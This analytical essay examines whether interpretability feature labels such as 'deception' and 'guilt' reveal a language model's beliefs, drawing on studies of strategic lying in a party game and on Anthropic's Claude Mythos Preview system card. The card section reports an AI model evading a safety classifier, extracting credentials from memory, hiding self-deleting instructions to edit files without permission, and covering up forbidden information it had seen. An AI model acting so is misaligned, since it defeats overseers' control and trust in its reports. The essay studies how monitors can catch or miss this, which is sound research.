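People describe one another's beliefs all the time without settling any of this. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a man arrives at the office without his keycard and says that he left it at home. Many propositions could describe his belief, such as that he left it on the bed, in a cupboard, in his coat pocket, or on some flat surface or other, and there may be no deeper fact about which one he holds. Smith and colleagues call this a residual indeterminacy of translation. We would still say that his coworkers know what he believes.

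Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief lets us predict its behaviour. They point out that people already treat language models this way. For example, a programmer may say that Google's Gemini model is confused because it thinks the project uses one tool for managing software packages when it uses another. The programmer corrects this in the prompt and expects the model to do better, without first having to find the belief inside the model.

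This is a strong reply to Quine and Stich. If "the model believes the user wants coffee" reliably predicts what the model will do, it would be odd to reject that description because the model has never tasted coffee, or because a more unusual description would predict the same things. Requiring every feature to have an exact content would set a standard that human beliefs don't meet either.

But the reply doesn't apply to a label that nobody has tested in this way. In every version of the keycard belief, the card is at home, so the man's colleagues can predict that he will look for it there. The vagueness is harmless because it concerns details they don't need. The possible meanings of a feature that fires on both "coffeeshop" and "coffin" share no such core, and they lead to quite different predictions.

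Most label tests also measure the wrong kind of prediction for supporting a claim about belief. Detection and fuzzing scores measure whether a label predicts when a feature fires, whereas Dennett's standard concerns how the whole system behaves. A label could have perfect precision and recall without helping us predict what the model will do next.

Researchers could test this by showing forecasters the start of many conversations and asking whether the assistant will go on to order coffee. One group would see only the text, a second would also see the labels of the active features, and a third would see the text with labels from some other conversation. If the groups were right 80, 81 and 80 per cent of the time, forecasters could predict almost as well from the text alone, without an SAE. If the second group reached 95 per cent and the others stayed at 80, the labels would be giving forecasters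 useful information that they didn't get from the text.

Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two lets an observer infer the third. A biologist who sees an animal approach a hidden store of food can assume that it wants to eat and infer that it believes the food is there. This kind of inference is harder with a language model because researchers are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. A change in the prompt may alter what the model believes or just make it play a role. And if a model only talks, there may be no action to check its words against. If a person says there is no food in the cupboard and then opens it to get some, his action shows that he didn't believe what he said. When a chatbot contradicts itself, an observer has only its statements to compare, and it isn't obvious which of them it believes.

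### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein think researchers should look for beliefs inside the model because its behaviour is limited evidence. Researchers can test a person's belief by offering a bet that pays a dollar if a statement is true, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Its internal states, though, are fully open to inspection. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses in producing its output. In the breakfast example, the model would need a representation of *the user wants coffee* and a tag marking it as true. A "coffee" feature is at most one part of that representation.

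They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** On settled questions where the model should know the answer, the tag should mostly be right.
- **Coherence.** The tags should fit together logically. A model that tags a statement as true should tag its negation as false, and rewording a statement shouldn't change its tag.
- **Uniformity.** The same representation should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
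- **Use.** The model should rely on the tag in producing its output, in a way that suits a belief.

A probe's accuracy alone is not enough to support a claim about belief. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true from false statements very well, but their datasets contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

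Later work suggests one way this could happen. According to Friedman and Duede, Bürger and colleagues found two truth directions in language models, one general and one that depends on whether a statement is negated. In a simplified version, call these directions **g** and **n**, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is …" | **g** + **n** | −**g** − **n** |
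| "Paris is not …" | **g** − **n** | −**g** + **n** |

A probe trained only on sentences without "not" would learn the combined direction **g** + **n**. Its score for a true negated sentence would then be

$$(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{n})\cdot(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{n}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

False negated sentences would also score 0, so the probe could only guess. An SAE feature with the same direction might look like a perfect "true statement" feature to a labeller who saw no negations. The simplified version can't be the whole explanation, because in it some training on negated sentences would have let the probes find **g**.

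Adding negations wouldn't rule out every rival interpretation either, because researchers can measure accuracy only on statements whose truth they know. On those statements, "true" largely coincides with "accepted by the scientific community" and "easy to verify online".

Coherence has the advantage that researchers can test it without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a coherent model shouldn't tag both "even" and "odd" as true. Burns and colleagues built a probe around this idea, but the probe also proved fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that too many other properties are coherent in the same way. For example, the set of claims that most Westerners believe is probably fairly consistent.

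The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against a uniform representation. They also say that uniformity is partly for the researchers' benefit. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but then researchers couldn't use one subject to learn how to read its beliefs about another. The same problem arises for a label that holds in café reviews but fails in medical papers.

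To test whether a model uses the tag, researchers can change it and see whether the model's choices get worse in the expected way. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model choosing what to take out in the rain recommends an umbrella over a newspaper. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should recommend the newspaper instead. Real cases are harder because a belief's effect depends on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from knowing the truth, but they would use it differently.

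These conditions have already improved some experiments. Williams and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark assembled new datasets to address the problems Herrmann and Levinstein identified, and used interventions to check that the representations they found affected the output. Friedman and Duede think the resulting evidence supports accuracy and uniformity, at least in sufficiently large models, but they see no consensus on whether language models have beliefs.

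### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that a state could largely meet all four conditions and still not be a belief. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A caterer who knows nothing about the guests might accept that they all want coffee and order accordingly. An assistant model might likewise accept something about its user. That acceptance would guide its output, fit with its other assumptions and work across many subjects, as a belief would.

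Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by how they change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas what someone accepts can depend on what is at stake. Researchers could therefore tell the assistant in some conversations that replacing a wrong order is free, and in others that it is expensive. If the assistant orders coffee right away in the first case but checks with the user in the second, it may only have been accepting that the user wants coffee.

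This test needs some care, because a believer who isn't certain would act in the same way. Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent confident that the user wants coffee, a wrong order costs *C*, and asking costs 1. Asking is worthwhile when

$$0.1\,C > 1$$

so the assistant should ask whenever a mistake costs more than 10, although its confidence hasn't changed. Researchers would have to vary the evidence as well as the stakes. If the user mentions having given up caffeine, a belief should weaken even when mistakes are free. A working assumption might survive.

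The case of intentions is similar. Friedman and Duede discuss work by Williams on models that plan a line's rhyming last word before writing the line. Even when a model has settled on one word, another rhyming word still influences how it writes the line. Williams counts this against calling the plan an intention, because intentions involve commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping a second one available. Researchers can't tell which description is right by looking at the active features, but they could block the first word and see whether the model moves smoothly to the second.

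They also draw a parallel with neuroscience. Researchers studying weakly electric fish had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body. They realised only when they watched the fish hunt that such signals mostly came from other fish, whereas prey produced signals confined to a small area. They then tried localised signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. A labeller who sees a feature's activations only on web text could make a similar mistake if the feature mainly affects the model's behaviour when it is using tools or negotiating with a user.

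Friedman and Duede's paper is a draft, and its case against probes is mostly conceptual. They say that current probes are too coarse to separate belief from acceptance, which leaves open whether better ones could. But a better probe would have to learn from examples of each, and someone would first have to decide which examples showed belief and which showed acceptance. Smith and colleagues describe the same obstacle for deception detectors, which nobody can evaluate without clear cases of deceptive and honest behaviour. Those cases have to be identified without relying on the detector being tested.

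In the breakfast example, researchers would first have to use the assistant's behaviour in many conversations to establish when it believes the user wants coffee. They could then check whether feature 4,071, or more plausibly some combination of features, is active in those conversations and not in others that merely mention coffee. If it is, its activity in a new conversation might be useful evidence of whether the assistant believes the user wants coffee, even before it has ordered anything.

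## How have labels such as "deception" fared as evidence about a model's mind?

Researchers have used labels such as "deception" and "guilt" to draw conclusions about what a model knows or intends. These labels are ambiguous in the same way as "sycophancy", because a feature labelled "deception" might fire on text about lying or when the model itself lies. A model summarising a spy novel processes a lot of text about deception without deceiving anyone. A model can also lie in a plain sentence such as "I am a Liberal", which contains no hint of deception.

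Nearly all lies in ordinary text are described by someone other than the liar. The label "deception" may therefore fit the snippets a labeller read without giving any reason to expect the feature to fire when the model itself deceives someone.

### Deception features that didn't fire

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, built a test in which lying helps the model win. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which some players hide which side they are on. They wrote a transcript of the earlier play, and the model joins in round 6 as the secret leader of the Fascists. The other players demand to know its side. The rules forbid lying, but the incoming president can pardon it, and a model that tells the truth will probably lose. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only two games. Models also lied in versions without the political theme, such as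 one between Snails and Slugs.

The researchers then looked at lies in the activations of Google's Gemma 2, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs. In most of the examples, the features automatically labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire. Only feature 5665, labelled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably. The researchers put their conclusion, "Our Current Safety Tools Are Blind", in their subtitle.

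They suggest that SAEs may not capture the mechanism behind strategic lying, or that the labels may be inaccurate. But the features and labels could both be fine, and the expectation that these features would fire when the model lies could be wrong. If the four labels describe topics, none of them applies to "I am a Liberal". It would be odd for a feature about misinformation in the news to fire during a party game.

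Researchers could test this with three versions of the same moment in the game. In the first, a narrator reports that the Fascist leader lied about which side he was on. In the other two, the model writes "I am a Liberal", once while playing the leader and once while playing a Liberal.

| What the feature responds to | Narrator reports the lie | Model lies | Model tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
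| Text about deception | fires | silent | silent |
| Secret roles as a topic | fires | fires | fires |
| The model's own lying | silent | fires | silent |

If the "deception and betrayal" feature did not activate even on the narrator's report, its label would probably be wrong. The last two columns use the same sentence, so any difference between them would have to come from the role the model is playing. This comparison matters most for feature 5665 because the game is about hidden roles. A feature for secrecy might activate just as strongly when an honest player speaks, and a monitor that relied on it would detect the game rather than lying.

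DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by steering more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B with a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Even with these features at their lowest setting, the model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. But when the researchers turned down features for bananas, the model stopped mentioning bananas.

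This comparison counts less against the "deception" label than it seems to, because the banana test checks whether a topic disappears from the text, while the deception test checks whether the model's behaviour changes. A fair equivalent would be to turn down a deception feature and see whether the model stops *mentioning* deception. If it did, the feature would be as easy to control as the banana one, and its label would correctly describe a topic.

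Bluffing in a party game may also not be the kind of deception that matters for safety. The model may be writing a line for a character, with no one to deceive. A feature that fires when a model lies to a real user about its work might reasonably not fire in the game.

In a second experiment, the researchers looked for relevant features without relying on their labels. They used 149 prompts that tempted a model, acting as a stock trader, to use inside information, and found the features that differed most between cases where it traded and cases where it refused. The two groups separated clearly, and DeLeeuw and colleagues think such patterns might support risk assessment. But the labels of the most distinctive features include "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", which suggests that the features distinguish trading from not trading. That is much easier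 than detecting dishonesty, and it is a different task, because a model can openly make an illegal trade without lying to anyone.

Starting from behaviour is still a good idea, provided the groups being compared differ in the right way. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* uses 3,573 pairs of responses, in which one response to a prompt conceals something and the other confesses it. The analysis averages the model's activations over each response, passes the average through an SAE, and tests every feature for a difference between the two groups. The significance threshold (about 0.00000076) is strict enough to allow for some 65,000 comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 43 features. But the procedure runs ready-made responses through the model, so the features may respond to how a confession reads, whether or not they would fire when the model decides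 to conceal something.

### Does turning down "deception" make a model honest?

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used deception features to examine whether a model's claims about itself are sincere. They first prompted seven commercial models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what, if anything, was "the direct subjective experience". Between 66 and 100 per cent of each model's answers described such an experience.

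The researchers compared this with three controls: a prompt to write about Roman history, a prompt to generate ideas about consciousness, and no preparation. Six of the models almost never described an experience in these conditions, but Claude 4 Opus described one in 82 per cent of trials after the history prompt and in every trial with no preparation.

The steering experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire features with labels including "Acts of deception and dishonesty", "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the focusing prompt, the researchers asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment and told it to answer honestly. In each trial, they turned two to four randomly chosen features all down or all up. The model said yes in 48 of 50 trials with the features turned down and in 8 of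 50 with them turned up.

Berg and colleagues argue that if the models' claims of experience were role-play, turning up role-play features should have produced more such claims. It produced fewer, so they suggest that models may be "roleplaying their denials of experience rather than their affirmations", though they don't conclude that the models are conscious.

They ran several controls with the same features:

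| Test | Features turned down | Features turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of experience after the focusing prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Claims of experience after any control prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 44% | 20% |
| Violent content, rated 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxic content, rated 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Political bias, rated 1 to 5 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

Turning the features down doesn't produce claims of experience by itself, since there were none after the control prompts. But companies train models both to avoid harmful content and to deny being conscious, and turning the features down might have weakened that training. If it had, the ratings of harmful content should have risen too, and they didn't. This is reasonable evidence against a general weakening, though a model's refusal to write violent text may be much harder to weaken than its denial of consciousness.

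TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Truthfulness was higher with the features turned down in 28 of the 29 categories that the researchers could compare. This is the best evidence that the features are related to honesty in general, because the questions aren't about consciousness.

However, this compares one kind of steering with another. An unsteered score would show whether turning the features down made the model more truthful or turning them up made it less so. Even with the features turned down, the model answered more than half the questions untruthfully. The questions are hard, and an honest speaker can get them wrong, just as someone who sincerely reports an experience may be mistaken about having one.

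The results would have a different explanation if the features respond to fiction and pretence as topics. Turning them up would lower truthfulness because fiction doesn't have to be accurate. It would also make the model bring up pretence when asked about consciousness, and the published examples contain a good deal of this language. With the features turned up, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as "a fabrication of awareness". It may have denied being conscious because steering made it write about illusions and fabrications.

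With the features turned down, that idea would be missing, and the model would tend to stay consistent with the text it had just written. "Yes. I am aware" is the obvious next line after a passage about attention attending to itself, but not after an essay on the Roman Empire, which would explain the zeros. On this reading, the 96 per cent measures how strongly the focusing prompt suggests a conscious narrator.

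If the features instead mark a persona, turning them down might stop the model from treating the narrator as a character without making the narrator's claims any truer. Berg and colleagues accept that a model might also imitate the way people describe their experiences without representing this as role-play, in which case role-play features would not reveal the imitation.

Both steering studies turned down a feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", apparently the same one. When DeLeeuw and colleagues did this in Llama 3.3 70B, the model went on lying about its side. If the feature controlled honesty in general, turning it down should have prevented at least some of those lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues' results are preliminary, and they used a setting of −1, outside the range of −0.6 to +0.6 that Berg and colleagues treated as stable. Even so, the two studies' results fit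 a feature for a topic or a writing style better than a control for honesty.

To help decide between the two readings, researchers could have the model write a sea captain's log in the first person, then ask it to answer honestly whether it is at sea at that moment. If the features control honesty, turning them down should make the model more likely to reply that it is a language model and isn't at sea. If they mark fiction or a persona, turning them down should make it more likely to say that it is at sea. The test would work with any narrator whose claims are plainly false of the model, and researchers wouldn't need to know whether the model is conscious.

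### How Anthropic used labels on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a long report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers used an SAE to study misbehaviour by early versions of the model, and for the first time they used features to monitor training on a large scale. The procedure had four steps:

1. An automated pipeline built pairs of texts that differed in a chosen concept, such as deception, unsafe behaviour or distress. The researchers used these to pick out features for each concept, and added other features they had noticed in individual transcripts.
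2. They sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's strongest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
3. A pipeline based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept, or writing fiction in which a character mentioned it.
4. They read the most worrying of the remaining groups themselves.

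The third step addresses the difference between text about a state and being in that state. It removes cases with an obvious innocent explanation, but only if the sorting pipeline recognises that explanation. The threshold also guarantees some false alarms. Each feature would flag about 1 per cent of transcripts like those in the calibration set, so 20 features firing independently would together flag about 18 per cent. Anthropic presents the results as case studies, which can't show how often a feature's label is right. Its later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 keeps the same basic procedure and cites the Mythos card as the precedent.

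### Guilt about empty files

In one flagged episode, Mythos Preview needed to delete files for a code change, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While the model was considering this workaround, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic infers that the model internally represented the workaround as morally wrong, and worries that training on such episodes could teach it to ignore restrictions.

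The strongest reading is that the model felt guilty, which Anthropic doesn't claim. Anthropic's reading requires the model to classify the action as wrong. A weaker reading is that the feature responds whenever someone does a task in a way they weren't meant to, much as a reader might expect an apology after "I couldn't delete the files, so I …". The feature might then track the kind of story the transcript resembles, without the model judging its own conduct.

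Researchers could rerun the episode after telling the model that it may empty the files if it can't delete them. A feature for perceived wrongdoing should then fire much less, while a feature for workarounds should fire about as strongly as before. They could also have the model read a log in which another engineer empties the files without permission. If the feature fired just as strongly on the log, "guilt" would be the wrong label, because guilt concerns one's own actions and the feature would be responding to wrongdoing in general.

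### Was the model aware of deceiving anyone?

The strength of Anthropic's conclusions varies by episode. In one, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign. When it eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory, features for security risks and unsafe code fired. Anthropic concludes that the model showed some awareness that its actions might be unsafe, but finds no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

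In another episode, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model looked for a way round the block. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text it was writing mentioned none of these. Its activation verbaliser, an early form of the NLA, described the workaround as a legitimate requirement of the task. Anthropic therefore interprets the features as tracking that the model was getting round a check, but doesn't take them as evidence that the model thought this was wrong.

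Anthropic draws a much stronger conclusion about a few rare cover-ups. It takes features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion as an indication that the model was "aware their actions were deceptive", even where the model's written reasoning left this unclear. TechRadar then reported, in *Anthropic detects strategic manipulation features in Claude Mythos*, that the model appeared to reason strategically and then hide its actions from the user. In its announcement of NLAs, Anthropic likewise described the model as thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task.

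The evidence for one cover-up depended very little on the labels. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It submitted the value without disclosing that it had seen it, and widened the margin of error around it, reasoning openly that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A reader could infer from that sentence alone that the model was trying to avoid suspicion.

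None of the worrying features fired when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the search was an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information fired once the answer appeared. But by then it was clear from the transcript that the model had information it wasn't supposed to have, so the features might have responded to this fact even if the model had no intention to cheat.

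Anthropic seems to infer too much from the features that fired when the model wrote that its actions were unintentional. These were features for "theft rationalization" and "just following orders", and Anthropic suggests that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But a feature that responds to excuses for taking something would also fire on an honest excuse, and by Anthropic's own account the search was accidental, so at least part of this excuse was true.

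The evidence for the other cover-up depends more on the labels. The model found a way to edit files without permission by hiding instructions in a configuration file, and it designed the instructions to delete themselves afterwards. It wrote in a code comment that this would keep later comparisons between files clean, which Anthropic accepts is technically plausible. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation fired, and the verbaliser's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

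These two tools' agreement is some corroboration, but both read the same model's activations. If those activations represented the model's code as the kind that attackers use to hide their tracks, both tools might produce words for concealment whatever the model's own purpose was. The verbaliser may invent details, so Anthropic again gives more weight to concepts that recur across tokens. This helps to filter out isolated inventions but is less effective against a consistent misreading.

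A matched test would help here too, with the model writing the same self-deleting code for a security team that had asked for it and knew what it did. If the concealment features fired just as strongly, they would be responding to a type of code. If they fired only when the user didn't know, the case that they track the model's own concealment would be much stronger.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic applies a stricter standard to similar labels. Features for "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle" fired when Mythos Preview, discussing its own situation, wrote about not wanting to perform emotions it didn't feel. Anthropic says these activations don't obviously indicate anything beyond the literal content of the text. There is some reason to treat the concealment features differently, because they fired on text that didn't mention concealment. But text can clearly depict an attempt at concealment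 without using any word for it.

### What steering showed about "unsafe and risky code"

Anthropic also tested whether some of these features affected the model's behaviour. In the missing-credentials episode, turning down the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model less likely to search for credentials, because it carried on by ordinary means without considering the idea. Turning the feature up also made the search less likely, because the model stopped, pointed out the danger and refused. In some other settings, moderately turning up a feature increased the bad behaviour, and turning it up further produced refusals.

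Anthropic calls this a dual role. The feature seems to carry both the idea of a risky action and a negative association with it, so a small increase may prompt the action and a large one may deter it. These effects are better evidence than activation alone that the model uses the feature as information about risk. They also make it hard to read the feature as a sign of intention, because strong activation could come before either the risky action or a refusal.

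These results may not hold as training continues. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, and it analyzed several early versions of the model. A label tested by steering one version would need testing again on the next.

### Emotions or situations?

Besides SAE features, Anthropic used emotion vectors, which are directions found by contrasting the model's activations on stories about characters with different emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that readings from these vectors have two possible explanations. The model may have internal states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. Or it may represent its situation, such as how many options remain and whether anyone is watching, and the vectors may pick up only the part that people tend to describe in emotional words.

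A simplified example shows what the second explanation would mean for monitoring. Let **p** be the direction for running out of options and **m** the direction for hiding a violation from someone who might notice, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The model's state is then

$$\mathbf{x} = u\,\mathbf{p} + v\,\mathbf{m}$$

where *u* and *v* measure how far each description applies. If the vector labelled "desperation" points along **p**, its reading is

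$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} = u$$

A model with no way to finish its task would get a high desperation reading. A model calmly hiding what it had done would have a large *v* but a *u* near zero, so its desperation reading would be near zero however much it was hiding. Steering along **p** would also leave *v* unchanged.

Peiris points to patterns that seem odd if emotions are the cause. In Anthropic's experiments, steering the model towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, and so did steering towards "perfectionist", a personality trait rather than an emotion. Peiris suggests that paranoia and perfectionism both put the model in a situation that calls for care. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once and negative ones make it stop and think.

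Some other evidence favours neither side. Mythos Preview's desperation reading rose as the model repeatedly failed at a task and fell when it found a way to cheat. Peiris attributes the fall to a change in the situation, but a desperate person would also feel relieved to find a way out. In another case, readings for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks this would be odd if the vectors tracked emotions, but people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

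Anthropic reported SAE features and verbaliser explanations for the two cover-ups, but no emotion readings. Peiris suggests measuring the emotion vectors on the same transcripts. The emotional interpretation would remain viable if the vectors moved together with the concealment features. If they stayed flat while those features activated strongly, a monitor based on emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour in the card.

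Peiris also proposes comparing the directions of features and emotion vectors. The emotion vectors closest to the "unsafe and risky code" feature include "hateful" and "disgusted", but their cosine similarity with it is only 0.13 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap). Anthropic doesn't report this figure for the concealment features. If their overlap with every emotion vector were close to zero, that would be another sign that emotion readings can miss them.

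Flat emotion readings would not show that "concealment" is the right label either. Peiris's argument also applies, less directly, to SAE features. Training finds their directions without a list of human concepts, but Anthropic started from such a list when it chose many of the features it monitored. A feature chosen using texts about deception might respond to a broader situation, such as having broken a rule where someone might check. "Concealment" would then describe what people often do in that situation, and the label would be applied even when the model goes on to confess.
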